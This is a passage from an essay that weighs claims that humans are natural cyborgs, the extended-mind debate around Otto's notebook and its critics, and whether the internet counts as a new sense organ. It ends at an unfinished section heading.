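Brey proposes that tools extend people's *means*, and need not extend any faculty. Someone who wants an apple ten feet up a tree she can't climb has only her body to work with until she finds a stick, a ladder or a chainsaw. Each adds to what she can do, whether or not it resembles anything her body does. Brey finds no counterexamples, and there probably aren't any, but the account is very broad. By his account, a landlord who hires an expert to work out how much rice to plant, and then labourers to plant it, has extended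 his own mental and physical abilities, yet nobody would say that the labourers are parts of the landlord. So a tool can extend its user without making her a cyborg, and the case that humans are already cyborgs has to rest on something other than tool use.

### The unfinished animal

Gehlen argued that humans are technological because of what they lack. In his view, they have weak senses, no natural weapons, no fur and unreliable instincts, so no particular environment suits them, and they survive by changing whatever environment they find. DRZE's *Man as a deficient being* traces this idea to his earlier book of 1940, and notes that others had suggested it before him but nobody had based a whole account of human beings on it.

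On this view, tools make up for humans' physical shortcomings in different ways. Weapons replace organs that humans never had, a hammer or a microscope strengthens organs they do have, and a cart spares them effort. A plane does all three, since it replaces the wings humans lack, outperforms flying animals and carries passengers while they sit still. Gehlen concluded that technology belongs to the essence of human beings. He also thought it was moving from replacing organs to replacing organic things in general, as when plastics replaced wood and coal replaced animal power.

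Gehlen assumes that humans' physical deficiencies came first and that tools compensated for them. But people might have weak jaws and small teeth *because* their ancestors had tools.

### An outside stomach

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, uses cooking as an example of humans' technological nature in The Technium's *We, the Domesticated Cyborg*. Heat softens food and begins to break it down, which teeth and guts would otherwise have to do. Kelly calls cooking a "supplemental external stomach", and says people had devised crude ways to cook by about 250,000 years ago. Cooking let them eat more kinds of food and evolve smaller teeth and jaw muscles. He concludes that "we humans began as cyborgs".

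The mechanism is plausible, but the date is a problem. Teeth and jaws had already shrunk considerably in *Homo erectus*, a human ancestor that appeared nearly two million years ago. The primatologist Richard Wrangham, who has done most to develop the cooking hypothesis, therefore thinks cooking began around then. His critics reply that the evidence of fire is too recent. Good traces go back about a million years, and fire becomes common at human sites only from around 400,000 years ago.

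Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman tested another explanation in 2016 by measuring how hard people had to chew raw meat and root vegetables. They estimated that early humans would have chewed about 17 percent less often and 26 percent less forcefully if meat made up a third of their diet and they used stone tools to slice the meat and pound the roots. If so, jaws could have begun to shrink before anyone cooked.

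This weakens Kelly's dates more than his example. Stone knives and hearths are both inventions, so on either account people's tools changed their bodies. Gehlen therefore can't treat all of the body's weakness as older than technology.

Calling the hearth an organ is a further step. A hermit crab has a soft abdomen because its ancestors took to living in empty snail shells, and it needs a shell far more urgently than anyone needs a phone, but the shell is still the crab's housing. Someone could argue that a fire does digest food, because digestion counts as digestion wherever it happens. That argument applies the parity principle to digestion, and it would need support independent of the evolutionary account.

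### Humans and tools arriving together

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler rejects Gehlen's order of events. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, explains why in a chapter of *Plessner's Philosophical Anthropology*, edited by de Mul (2014). The ancient Greeks distinguished *physis*, nature, which makes itself as a flower does, from *technè*, which people make. Stiegler thinks the distinction fails for human beings, because what we call human developed in surroundings that tools had already changed. In his view, humans were never complete but needy beings who only later took up tools. He calls this "originary technicity", meaning that people were technical from the start.

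Cooking and stone knives fit Stiegler's view well, since our ancestors processed their food before they had teeth like ours. Apes existed before stone knives, but Stiegler claims they were not yet human. Whether he is right depends partly on where one draws the line. Someone who draws it at walking upright, which came well before the oldest known stone tools, will say that humans came first.

The German philosopher Helmuth Plessner reached a similar conclusion in 1928 without relying on prehistory. He sorted things by how they relate to their own boundaries. A stone stops at its edges. A plant exchanges material with its surroundings across its boundary, but has no centre from which to experience the exchange. An animal has such a centre and acts from it. A human being also has a relation to that centre. For example, a hungry person, unlike a hungry dog, knows that they are hungry and may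 decide to fast.

Plessner called this *eccentric positionality*, meaning literally that such creatures stand outside their own centre. They have to decide how to live, and they make tools, clothes and customs to have something settled to live by. That's why he called humans artificial by nature. Gehlen thought people need technology because they are badly equipped, but Plessner's account would apply even if they had fur and claws. Rasini adds in *Artificialità naturale* that Gehlen's humans become artificial through and through, while Plessner's remain natural beings whose nature makes them artificial.

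De Mul thinks Plessner's argument justifies saying that humans "have always been cyborgs", beings made of organic and technological parts. He concedes that knives, cars, books and computers aren't strictly part of the biological body. But once they enter human life, he says, they become part of the body scheme (roughly, a person's working sense of her own body) and of her cognitive structure. Nothing in Plessner's account of plants, animals and people supports this claim. Even if humans can't help making things, it doesn't follow that those things become part of them. To show that they do, de Mul needs something like the arguments about Tetris and Otto's notebook, or evidence about how tools affect the brain.

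### What Haraway and Sorgner want from the cyborg

Donna Haraway's manifesto, first published in 1985, makes a different kind of claim, though it often appears alongside works that hold this view. It dates the cyborg to the late twentieth century, when, in Haraway's view, the boundaries between human and animal and between organism and machine had broken down. Verbeek nonetheless attributes the phrase "we have always been cyborgs" to her.

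Haraway used the cyborg to argue with other feminists, some of whom based their politics on a nature that all women share or on a lost harmony with the earth. A cyborg, part animal and part machine, has no innocent origin to return to. Haraway thought that feminists could do without one too, and could form alliances around common aims. She knew that cyborgs came out of military and industrial research, but didn't think they had to serve military or industrial aims. The manifesto ends, "I would rather be a cyborg than a goddess". Evidence about prehistoric jaws has little bearing on her argument.

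The German philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner does mean "always" in the title of his 2021 book, *We Have Always Been Cyborgs*, which Beranek (2023) reviews. Sorgner takes "cyborg" literally as "steered organism" and holds that people have steered themselves since the dawn of *Homo sapiens* through a series of upgrades, including language, education and vaccination. Devices that connect brains to computers would be the next upgrade. This differs greatly from Clynes and Kline's cyborg, which was supposed to regulate itself so that the astronaut would not have to steer.

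Sorgner is a transhumanist, someone who thinks people should use technology to enhance human beings, and he uses the claim about the past to answer an objection. If humans have always modified themselves and benefited from it, he thinks, it makes little sense to regard nature as pure and technology as suspect. He compares parents who might genetically enhance a child with parents who educate one, since both decide for someone who can't yet decide. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who objects to parents shaping children at all. But most people who worry about genetic enhancement already accept schools, and object to something specific to genetic changes, such as their being hard to undo. The long history of self-modification doesn't answer that objection, but Sorgner responds to it separately by pointing to new techniques for silencing genes.

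### Ihde's four relations, and a fifth

Don Ihde, an American philosopher of technology, was more interested in how people experience particular devices than in what humans essentially are. He described four relations between people and technology, which Verbeek sets out in his chapter:

- *Embodiment*: a person looks through her glasses and not at them, so they become part of how she sees.
- *Hermeneutic*, meaning that it involves interpretation: she reads a thermometer to find out how cold it is, but doesn't feel the cold by reading it.
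- *Alterity*, or otherness: she deals with a device as something facing her, as when she sets the heating controls.
- *Background*: the hum of a computer fan surrounds what she's doing without her attending to it.

The embodiment relation is closest to the transparency Clark found in Otto's notebook, but Ihde insists that this transparency is never complete. The wearer of a peg leg can feel a pavement's texture by sliding the leg along it, perhaps better than she could with toes, but she will never feel through the leg that the pavement is hot.

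In *Cyborg intentionality*, Verbeek extends the list to cases where the technology merges with the person. (Intentionality is the philosophical term for the way experience is directed at things.) He argues that you can take off your glasses and say what they contributed, but when a deaf person hears through a cochlear implant, the person and the device do the hearing together, and their contributions can't be separated.

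Other philosophers have found the new category awkward. *Embodying a translation technology* concludes that life with a cochlear implant defies easy classification. That seems right, because the user has to learn to interpret the signals, as with a thermometer, then hears through them, as with glasses, and can take off the external processor at night. *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity* raises a deeper difficulty. Saying that a human and a device have merged seems to assume that something purely human existed beforehand. Verbeek can't easily hold that humans and devices merge while also accepting Stiegler's view, which he endorses in his chapter.

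### Ihde's teeth, heart and knees

Ihde also wrote about becoming a cyborg himself, in an essay called *Aging*, subtitled "I Don't Want to Be a Cyborg". The process began when he was a graduate student and a grain of sand in a mussel broke one of his teeth. He eventually had five crowns, which he could always tell from real teeth with his tongue. In 2006 surgeons put a stent, a small mesh tube, into one of his heart arteries, and he never felt it. Two years later he had open-heart surgery. Partly because he wanted to be less of a cyborg, he chose a surgeon who preferred to repair a faulty valve, using a plastic ring to hold it in place, rather than replace it with a metal or animal one.

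His knees came next, as he describes in *Aging Cyborg, III, IV, V, VI, and VII*. At 76 he had partial implants put into both in a single day. They stopped the pain, but in 2013 bacteria infected one of them. Surgeons had to remove it, fit a temporary joint made of a kind of concrete, and then put in a full replacement. He could walk well afterwards but could no longer ski cross-country. The lenses he received for cataracts were more successful. He no longer needed reading glasses, and he thought the lenses came close to actual enhancement.

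Ihde would have chosen most of his implants again, but he resisted the word "cyborg" because he thought it carried a *technofantasy*. People want a technology's power and also want not to notice it, as though it had become them. Ihde thinks this wish contradicts itself, because a technology can give you a new power only by changing your experience. Real implants wear out, get infected and involve trade-offs, and most of his were ways of holding off old age. He quotes Vivian Sobchack, a scholar with an artificial leg, who also wants the leg to become transparent to her but says she is "not a cyborg". Ihde himself gave in to the word after his heart surgery, writing, "Better to be partially cyborg than dead."

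### Whether the word still distinguishes anything

Ihde also wrote that he was "more cyborg than ever", which makes sense only if being a cyborg is a matter of degree. If all humans are cyborgs by nature, he was as much a cyborg before his first broken tooth as he was after his second knee replacement.

Dierk Spreen makes this objection in de Mul's volume. He is unconvinced that we have always been cyborgs, because putting self-regulating devices into bodies is plainly a recent achievement. He proposes that someone becomes a cyborg when technology crosses the skin, and becomes an ordinary human again if the device is removed, as an implanted chip can be. This test is usable but not very sharp. Spreen cites estimates that between 10 and 50 percent of people in the Western world are cyborgs, and a range that wide suggests disagreement about whether things like dental work count. Manfred Clynes,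 who invented the word, used it even more loosely. Spreen quotes him saying, 35 years after the article on the rat, that a man on a bicycle "virtually has become a cyborg".

Spreen and de Mul both start from Plessner's idea of natural artificiality. De Mul infers that all humans are cyborgs, while Spreen infers that people with implants are still human. These conclusions are compatible, and Verbeek accepts both. But Spreen's conclusion depends on the word "cyborg" applying to only some people.

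Defenders of this view can reply that a description true of everyone may still be worth giving if enough people deny it. "Humans are animals" doesn't distinguish one person from another, but it was controversial. Verbeek thinks people deny that technology is a basic part of being human. They imagine a pure human condition that machines might take us away from, and he says no such condition ever existed.

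Verbeek applies this to a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease whose doctors implanted electrodes in his brain. The patient's movement improved greatly, but he lost his inhibitions, had affairs and spent all his money. He didn't notice the change until the doctors switched the device off, which left him bedridden again. No setting in between seemed to work, so he chose to keep the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital that could protect him from himself. Verbeek argues that the man remained human, because people have always shaped how they relate to themselves through customs and interpretations, and the electrodes let him do it more directly.

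That is a good answer to someone who thinks the device made the patient less than human, but it doesn't help decide which life he should have chosen. It also doesn't need the word "cyborg". Plessner made the same point with the phrase "artificial by nature", which doesn't suggest that anyone has metal parts. Nor does this view support the claim that phones have turned us into cyborgs, because it implies that someone who gives up her phone is as much a cyborg as she was before.

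## The case that a tool is used and is not part of its user

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, American philosophers and two of the best-known critics of the extended mind, accept that digestion can happen outside an animal's body. Some spiders inject their prey with enzymes and then suck out the partly digested result, and rabbits and chickens eat their own droppings after bacteria have had longer to break them down. The chemistry is so similar to the gut's that it counts as digestion. *The bounds of cognition* (Adams and Aizawa, 2001) argues that thinking could also have happened outside the body, but that in fact it doesn't. When a woman cuts branches with lopping shears, the processes in her muscles don't extend into the blades, even if we treat her and the shears as one system. Adams and Aizawa think the same is true of a brain and a notebook.

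The critics accept the parity principle, but Clark and Chalmers need two more claims to show that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. The notebook entry has to do the same job as Inga's memory, and an address that Inga isn't currently thinking about has to be part of her mind already. Some critics deny the first claim, and others deny that stored information is, strictly speaking, part of anyone's mind. A third argument grants both claims and tries to show that they lead to an absurd result.

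### The pencil and the mathematician

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that Clark's view commits the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is to infer that something is part of a person's thinking because it interacts closely with her. They illustrate the mistake by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answering, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." A motor nerve interacts closely with the muscle it controls but is not part of it. Similarly, someone could carry a rock everywhere, consult it often and trust it completely without the rock becoming part of his memory.

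Clark answers a similar complaint in "Memento's Revenge" by agreeing that the notebook can't think on its own and pointing out that a neuron can't either. This answers the joke, since nobody claimed that pencils do arithmetic, but it doesn't answer the charge of fallacy. Clark and Chalmers came close to committing the fallacy when they discussed Tetris, because much of their case for counting the screen as part of the player's mind was that the screen and the player influence each other. Their argument about Otto is stronger. It holds that the notebook entry does for him what memory does for Inga, and a rock can't do that because it has no address on it.

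The objection shows that defenders of the extended mind need to explain what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no settled account of this. They propose two necessary conditions, one about meaning and one about how the process works.

### Marks that mean something by agreement

The writing in Otto's notebook means something only because English speakers agree on what the marks stand for. Philosophers call meaning that rests on agreement *derived*, and Adams and Aizawa hold that cognition always involves some underived meaning. They argue that brain states, unlike the marks in the notebook, don't get their meaning by agreement, because people have to be able to pick something out before they can agree on what it means. People can pick out a yellow flag and agree that it means surrender, but at present nobody can pick out the neurons that carry a particular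 thought, except by working back from what the person seems to be thinking.

Clark's counterexample is someone who solves a problem by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets, as in a Venn diagram. Convention gives the overlap its meaning, yet picturing the circles is plainly thinking. Adams and Aizawa reply, convincingly, that convention explains what circles on paper mean, and that what gives a mental image its meaning is a separate question. Nobody could picture a car before there were cars, but that doesn't make mental images of cars conventional.

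Clark's better argument imagines Martians who store images of printed words in their heads and read them off later, much as some human memory performers do with a page of text. We would call that memory, although what it stores is writing. So we can fairly require only that conventional marks connect with states that have meaning of their own, as Otto's do whenever he reads them. Adams and Aizawa had already granted that it is unclear how much of a cognitive process must have underived meaning, and they insist only that a process with none is not cognitive. But whether Otto's remembering has any depends on how much of the process you count. The notebook alone has none, while Otto and the notebook together have plenty, and their condition doesn't specify which to examine. Menary (2010) also complains that Adams and Aizawa have no theory of how underived meaning arises. That is fair, though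 philosophers have several rival theories and agree on none.

Adams and Aizawa's other condition concerns how information is processed. They say that the brain does this by its own principles and that cameras, phones and DVD players use different ones, which is why these gadgets can't process language, recognise faces in varied conditions or drive a car. Machines now do all of those things, so the examples are out of date. The claim that machines and brains work by different principles has held up better, since a phone may recognise its owner's face by steps quite unlike the brain's. Adams and Aizawa also think that a science covering brains together with notebooks, string and phones would have nothing general to discover.

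Clark replies that nobody can know this without empirical research, and that the brain also contains a mixture of processes. Seeing a cup consciously and using vision to guide your hand to it arguably depend on different mechanisms. He suspects that inner processes differ from outer ones no more than they differ from one another. The study of the mind might turn out to be like the study of home audio, which is a good topic but not a unified science. Adams and Aizawa answer that he should identify one interesting regularity that holds for both brains and tools.

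### What human memory does and notebooks don't

Robert Rupert, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), went to the psychology of memory to see whether there were any.

In one kind of experiment, people memorise pairs of names, such as the married couple John and Sally. The experimenters then say that everyone has divorced and remarried, and the volunteers have to learn the new couples. They learn these significantly more slowly than the first list, and more slowly than a list of entirely new names, because the old pairings get in the way. Psychologists call this *interference*, and similar effects occur when people learn stories, multiplication tables and much else. A volunteer with a notepad can write down "John, Mary" and read out "Mary" when asked about John. The old pairing doesn't interfere, and there is no learning curve.

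People remember material better when they have made up something about it themselves, which is called the *generation effect*. In 1969 Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower had volunteers learn word pairs such as "cow" and "ball". Some read a sentence they were given, like "The cow chased the ball", and others composed their own. When they later saw "cow" and had to supply its partner, the people who had composed sentences did significantly better. If both groups could look up the pairs in a notepad, there would be no reason to expect any difference, because the answer would be on the page whoever wrote the sentence.

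Rupert considers whether a notepad could show the same effects as human memory. If the notepad is a mess, having composed a sentence yourself might help you find the right page, but that advantage would vanish if you wrote everything on one page. People can't choose to switch these effects off in their own memories, whereas a notepad shows them only if somebody sets it up that way. He concludes that inner memory and outside records are different kinds of thing.

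A defender could retreat to a broader category, in which remembering something is just having some sort of access to it. Rupert asks what this category would explain. A man who lives in a library would "remember", in this broad sense, everything in its books. He could answer questions that other people get wrong, but so could most people, given enough time and a reason to look. To understand how he does it, we would need to know how he finds things, which brings back the difference between looking something up and recalling it.

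Embedded cognition explains all this by assuming only that the person has an ordinary memory and can read. On this view, the surroundings still matter. Rupert describes a man in a room where the only other living thing is his best friend. To turn and speak to her, he can just look for whatever is moving, so he doesn't need to search a detailed inner picture of the room for someone matching her description. The room saves his brain a lot of work, but there is no need to count it as part of his mind. When two theories explain the facts equally well, Rupert prefers the one that overturns less of what we already think.

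Clark accepts these differences. Unlike memories, the entries in Otto's notebook don't shift and merge when he isn't using them, and a psychologist who could plant a false memory in someone's head would need a different method to plant a false entry in the notebook. But Clark says that what matters is how the information guides Otto once he has it. He adds that rote learning is odd too. You may have to run through five lines of a poem to get to the sixth, and you can learn a poem in Latin without understanding a word, yet it is still memory. Michael Wheeler, another defender, also accepts such differences but denies that they matter.

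How much of the extended mind thesis this saves depends on what the thesis is used for. Rupert makes a good case that Clark and Chalmers's wider notion of belief would hinder anyone studying memory, though the notion still helps to predict where Otto will walk. The evidence also does little against Clark's other idea, that tools complement the brain, since human memory can confuse Sally with Mary and a record that never does so is useful for that reason. But complementing the brain does not by itself make the record part of the person. Without some further reason to call it that, Rupert's preference for the less disruptive theory should prevail.

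### Only what Otto is thinking now

The philosopher Keith Butler suggested that the brain is special because it always has final control over what a person does. Clark replied that if final control is what matters, the mind might shrink to the frontal lobes, and everything a person knows but isn't using would fall outside it. He thought no one would want this result. Brie Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, accepts much the same result for other reasons.

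Gertler agrees with Clark and Chalmers that Otto's notebook and the beliefs stored in his brain have the same status, but she concludes that, strictly speaking, neither is part of his mind. In her view, the mind, in the sense that matters to who someone is, consists of *occurrent* states, such as the thoughts, sensations and desires a person is having now. She counts stored beliefs as mental only in a secondary way, because they can become occurrent or shape the states that do.

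One of Gertler's reasons is that each of us seems to have a special way of knowing our own minds. I can tell what I believe by reflecting, but you have to watch me or ask. She imagines that Otto has an identical twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. The two share one notebook, trust each other's entries as much as their own, and can't tell who wrote what. If the notebook holds Otto's beliefs, it holds Ingo's too, so the brothers share a single belief about where the museum is, rather than having two that match. Ingo can inspect that belief exactly as well as Otto can.

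Gertler argues that Otto lacks special access even to the fact that the belief is *his*. In Gertler's example, someone swaps his notebook for an hour with a copy that gives the museum's address as 51st Street. The copy isn't there long enough to become part of Otto's mind, so if he opens it to find out what he believes, he will get the wrong answer about his own belief, and reflecting won't help him.

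Clark replies to a similar worry from Martin Davies by saying that private access is an accident of how brains work. Clark says that if scientists found a way for you to tap into his memories now and then, they would still be his. As for mistakes, Inga can misremember too. These replies are reasonable, but they defend the view by loosening the link between a mind and its owner's special knowledge of it, and Gertler thinks that link is a large part of what a self is.

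Gertler also argues that the notebook isn't essential to explaining what Otto does. Otto's twin from Clark and Chalmers's example, who wrote down 51st Street by mistake, walks to the wrong place only because he reads the entry and comes to think "51st Street". If he misread it as 53rd, he would go the right way. So once we fix what each man is consciously thinking, changing the notebook changes nothing. But a cause can still help explain an action when it works through a later cause. Otherwise, the same reasoning would rule out conscious thoughts, because once we fix the nerve signals going to Otto's legs, changing what he's thinking won't change where he walks either.

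The narrow view, which limits the mind to present conscious processing, still stands because it doesn't depend on that argument. But it implies that a person in dreamless sleep, strictly speaking, has nothing in her mind, not even her political convictions or her knowledge of French. Clark calls the view consistent but unattractive, and he doesn't claim to refute it.

He and Chalmers also need part of it, since they are content to leave consciousness inside the head. Farkas (2019) argues in *Extended mental features* that this undermines their Tetris example. A player watching a piece turn on the screen has a conscious experience. Suppose a freak accident produced an exact duplicate of her brain with no screen in front of it. If the experience depends only on the brain, the duplicate would hallucinate the screen perfectly and could judge from the hallucination whether the piece fits. The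 screen would then cause the player's thinking without being part of it. Clark could reply that the duplicate gets its picture of the turned piece by chance, while in the real case the computer turned the piece. That's true, but it doesn't settle whether the turning was part of her thinking, which is the point in dispute.

### The parity principle in reverse

Sam Coleman, in *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends*, reverses the parity principle. If part of the head does something that we would readily refuse to call mental if it happened outside, then that part of the head isn't mental either. Hardly anyone is tempted to call an address stored in a notebook a belief, so by this test the address stored in Inga's brain isn't a belief until she thinks of it. Consciousness passes the test, because people can make sense of out-of-body experiences, and one that really took place outside the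 body would still be an experience.

Like the original, this principle ignores location, but it leads to Gertler's conclusion rather than Clark's. Coleman doesn't recommend it. He objects that both principles sound fair and have surprising results, so we can choose between them only if we have already decided whether minds can extend. If that's right, Clark and Chalmers assumed what they set out to prove.

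The charge is a little too strong. Someone who is very sure that Inga knew the address all along, and only fairly sure that Otto didn't, has a reason to apply the principle in Clark's direction, even if she has never thought about extended minds. But many people are equally sure of both. They can avoid the choice by denying that Inga's memory and Otto's notebook do the same job, since both principles assume that they do. Rupert's evidence is therefore more important than it first looks, because it offers the only way to accept Inga's stored beliefs and reject Otto's without saying that the skull matters in itself.

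### How much would count

Mark Sprevak, a philosopher at Edinburgh, argues against Clark without accepting any of the critics' claims about location. *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind* (Drayson, 2010) sets out his argument and replies to it. The argument starts from functionalism. Most functionalists want to allow that Martians could have minds, even with a different biology and different reaction times, so they have to describe the job of a belief fairly loosely. A Martian's memory might consist of ink marks inside its head. If the description is loose enough to count those marks as beliefs, it also counts the marks in Otto's notebook, so up to this point the argument supports Clark.

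Sprevak imagines that his computer contains a program for working out the dates of the Mayan calendar 5,000 years ahead. He has never run it and doesn't know it's there. A Martian might be born with the same program in its head, as a by-product of its genes, and never use it. If the Martian's program is one of its mental processes, then by parity the program on the computer is one of Sprevak's. He considers this absurd and blames functionalism. Clark can't easily avoid the conclusion by describing more strictly what a mental process does, because a description strict enough to exclude the calendar program may also exclude the notebook.

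Drayson reports Wheeler's reply that being inside a Martian's head doesn't make a process mental. Much of what happens in human heads, such as the control of breathing, isn't thinking. The calendar program would count as mental only if it were well connected to the rest of what the Martian knows and does, and the better connected it is, the less it resembles a forgotten file on a computer. This seems right, and it answers the calendar example. Drayson adds that the conditions of constant use, easy access and trust were meant only to describe stored beliefs, so it doesn't matter that imagination or vision fails to meet them. But she admits that defenders would then need a separate list of conditions for every other kind of mental state, which is a demanding requirement.

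Other critics doubt that functionalism makes Otto's notebook part of his mind. In *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, Wadham denies that the everyday version, which defines belief by the role people ordinarily think it plays, implies an extended mind. Rupert offers a test sentence, "Yesterday I saw my memory of last week's trip to the beach". It sounds wrong, and if people ordinarily think that a memory can't be looked at, then by ordinary thinking the entries in Otto's notebook aren't memories.

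Philosophers call the more familiar version of the worry *cognitive bloat*. If a phone qualifies, the mind seems to expand to include everything the phone can reach. Rupert made the point in 2004 using directory enquiries. Otto can always ring the operator, does so whenever he needs a number, and believes what he hears. By the tests of use, access and trust, he already believes the phone number of everyone listed. Requiring that he once consciously accepted the information avoids this result, but acceptance happens in the head. Rupert says that once something in the head determines what Otto believes, it's more natural to see the notebook as something he uses. He also considers a substitute condition that Clark once proposed, that the resource must be tailored to its user. He objects that if Otto were a king and ordered his subjects to compile a telephone directory for him personally, he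 still wouldn't know the numbers in it.

Clark and Chalmers can still keep the condition, which also excludes most of the web. They need to claim only that some of a person's beliefs lie partly outside the head, not that the head has no special role, and Rupert concedes that this is consistent.

Another, simpler reason not to extend the mind to everything online is that beliefs work without prompting. Someone who believes that the bakery closes on Mondays doesn't go there on a Monday, but someone who could easily have looked it up goes and finds the door locked. Most online information can't guide people this way, because they have to think to search for it, however quick the search. By this standard, a phone calendar that buzzes an hour before a dentist appointment is more like memory than a search engine is.

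Another objection to counting the internet as part of the mind is one Kim Sterelny raised against notebooks. Records outside the body sit where other people can reach them, and some of those people want to deceive us. Signals inside the body mostly come from parts that have evolved to cooperate. We therefore check what we see and read in a way that we don't check our own memories. Clark replies that often we don't check. People watching a short film can miss large changes to the scene while their attention is elsewhere, and he thinks this is because the brain treats the world as a reliable store to consult when needed. If Otto began to suspect tampering and double-checked his entries, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. Likewise, someone who thinks aliens are putting thoughts into his head treats his own thoughts as warily as the rest of us treat a stranger's claims. The reply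 works for a notebook that nobody else touches, but it is much weaker for the web, where people with something to sell write a lot of what we read.

### The trouble with "natural-born"

Evan Selinger and Timothy Engström object to the word "cyborg" itself. In *A Moratorium on Cyborgs* (2008), they treat Clark's phrase "natural-born cyborgs" as a prime example of a technological metaphor that people have started to take literally. Once people think of the mind as a kind of computer, it seems obvious that other computers could join it. Selinger and Engström think the description then becomes advice about how people ought to change their minds and bodies to get the most out of technology.

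The criticism is right that the word "natural" makes each new device sound like the next step in something people have always done and benefited from. It doesn't bear on whether Otto's notebook holds his beliefs, and Clark could drop the word and keep the theory. But he still argues this way in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he says that it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems that take in non-biological resources. Even if that's true, it doesn't help someone decide whether to let a chatbot draft her letters, because people have always taken up bad tools as well as good ones.

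### A fact about minds, or a way of describing them

Adams and Aizawa think there is a fact about where thinking happens, just as there is about where spiders digest their food. Clark and Chalmers sometimes wrote as if they agreed, saying that their broader notion of belief picked out something more like a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not we have a word for it. In "Memento's Revenge", Clark claims only that information counts as a belief if the person typically trusts it and it guides her reasoning and choices in ways close enough to the usual ones that she could live among ordinary people without constant misunderstandings. He says he doesn't see how to argue further with anyone whose intuitions differ.

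Rupert hoped that research would settle the dispute between extended and embedded cognition by showing which theory led to more discoveries. The two theories give opposite answers about where the mind ends, but Sprevak argues in *Inference to the hypothesis of extended cognition* that each can explain whatever the other can, so explanatory success doesn't favor either. For example, supporters of both theories would expect Otto to make the same glances at his notebook.

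In *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition*, David Kaplan hopes to break the deadlock with a general account of what makes something a working part of a mechanism. Roughly, the part must affect the whole and the whole must affect the part. Damaging a heart valve makes the heart pump badly, and making the heart beat faster makes the valve open and shut faster. The air in the room fails this test because a faster heartbeat has almost no effect on it. Otto's notebook is harder to classify. Changing the entry sends him to the wrong street, but the entry doesn't change when he remembers the address. A defender of the extended mind will say that the notebook does change, since Otto opens it and turns the pages. Whether that's enough depends on whether the mechanism is Otto's remembering or his reading, so the test can't settle the dispute without first assuming an answer to it.

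Clark once planned a paper with the philosopher Jesse Prinz arguing that "mind" doesn't pick out any one thing that science could study. He gave up on the idea, but he concedes that people use the word for both conscious experience and the stored knowledge that shapes what they do. This is probably why the argument has lasted so long. Gertler focuses on conscious experience, which stays in the head even by Clark's account, while Clark focuses on stored knowledge, which he thinks can include what is in Otto's notebook. Once everyone agrees on the facts about where experience happens, which records guide Otto and how those records differ from memories, there may be no further fact about where his mind ends, only a choice between descriptions that suit different purposes.

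## The case that the internet is a sense organ

Someone who thinks the mind stays inside the head can still accept that people have gained a new sense, because a sense only has to bring information to the mind, wherever the mind is. The claim that the internet is a sense organ therefore doesn't require settling the debate over Otto's notebook, but it does require that something artificial can be a sense organ. In the seventeenth century, Descartes came close to saying that it can.

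### The blind man's stick

In the *Optics* (1637), Descartes asks readers to remember finding their way over rough ground at night with a stick. Through the stick they could feel whether they had reached a tree, sand, water or mud, though the feeling was vague if they had little practice. People born blind have used a stick all their lives, and he thinks they feel things with it so exactly that one might almost call it "the organ of some sixth sense".

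Descartes held that light is a very fast movement that passes through the air to the eye, as the resistance of a stone passes along a blind man's stick to his hand. On this account, ordinary sight already reaches its objects through something outside the body.

Later in the *Optics*, in a passage translated in *The Philosophical Writings of Descartes*, the blind man holds a stick in each hand and brings the tips together at a point. He doesn't know how long the sticks are, but he can tell where the point is from the distance between his hands and the angle of each stick, "as if by a natural geometry". If his hands are 40 centimetres apart and each stick makes an angle of 70 degrees with the line between them, the tips meet about 55 centimetres in front of him. Descartes thought that two eyes judge distance similarly, from how far they turn towards each other. He added that the man can attend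 to a place further along the line of the stick without thinking about where his hand is, which is close to what Clark calls transparency.

Learning to use a cane takes practice. *Lived Experiences of Learning to Use a Long Cane* describes a woman, Alice, who said that at first the cane "was not my pal". It once misled her into thinking the floor rose in the corner of a corridor, and she almost fell. The cane began to give her information "by itself" only after she had mastered the movements.

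### Parts we never had

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, discussed artificial limbs in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a book from the early 1960s. A man who has lost a hand at the wrist still has most of the muscles that moved it, and when he tenses them they produce electrical signals that can steer a motorised hand. The motorised hand can't feel, so Wiener suggested putting pressure gauges in its fingers and connecting them to vibrators on the skin of the stump. The man could then learn to use the vibrations as touch.

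Wiener saw no reason for engineers to stop at replacing lost body parts, and wrote of "a prosthesis of parts which we do not have". A ship's depth sounder detects echoes as a dolphin does, and an aeroplane's radar takes the place of an eagle's eyes. These are much looser examples than the prosthetic hand, because its wearer feels vibrations on his skin, while a ship's officer reads a depth off an instrument. Most people use the internet more as the officer uses the depth sounder.

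In *Understanding Media* (1964), Marshall McLuhan argued that print extends the eye and radio the ear, while electric media, starting with the telegraph, extend the whole central nervous system around the planet and involve people in distant events as they happen. This can be read as a prediction of the internet, but nerves only carry what the sense organs pick up. If cables are nerves, the sense organs would have to be the things at their ends, such as cameras, weather stations and people with something to report.

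The artist Terence Koh called the internet a sense in 2010, when the website Edge asked scientists, writers and artists how the internet was changing the way they think. In *a completely new form of sense*, he writes that people have always experienced reality through sight, smell, touch, hearing and taste, and that the internet is adding something new to these. He admits that he can't define it, but says that it affects even people who have no computer and that it creates a new "i" that is also a "we".

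The remark about people without computers undermines the claim. A farmer who has never been online may lose money because distant traders reacted to something they read there, but being affected by the internet isn't the same as sensing through it. Koh may mean that humanity as a whole has gained a sense. That would be a claim about a collective mind, and he doesn't argue that there is one.

Tom Chatfield is more careful in The Guardian's *The human-machine boundary* (2016), which he wrote while playing Pokémon Go, a game that shows cartoon creatures on a phone's camera image of the player's surroundings. He compares this to a sixth sense and says it is "Perhaps" a new sensory organ, but notes that seeing infrared would show him more of what is really there, while his phone shows him things that exist only in the network.

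### The argument at its strongest

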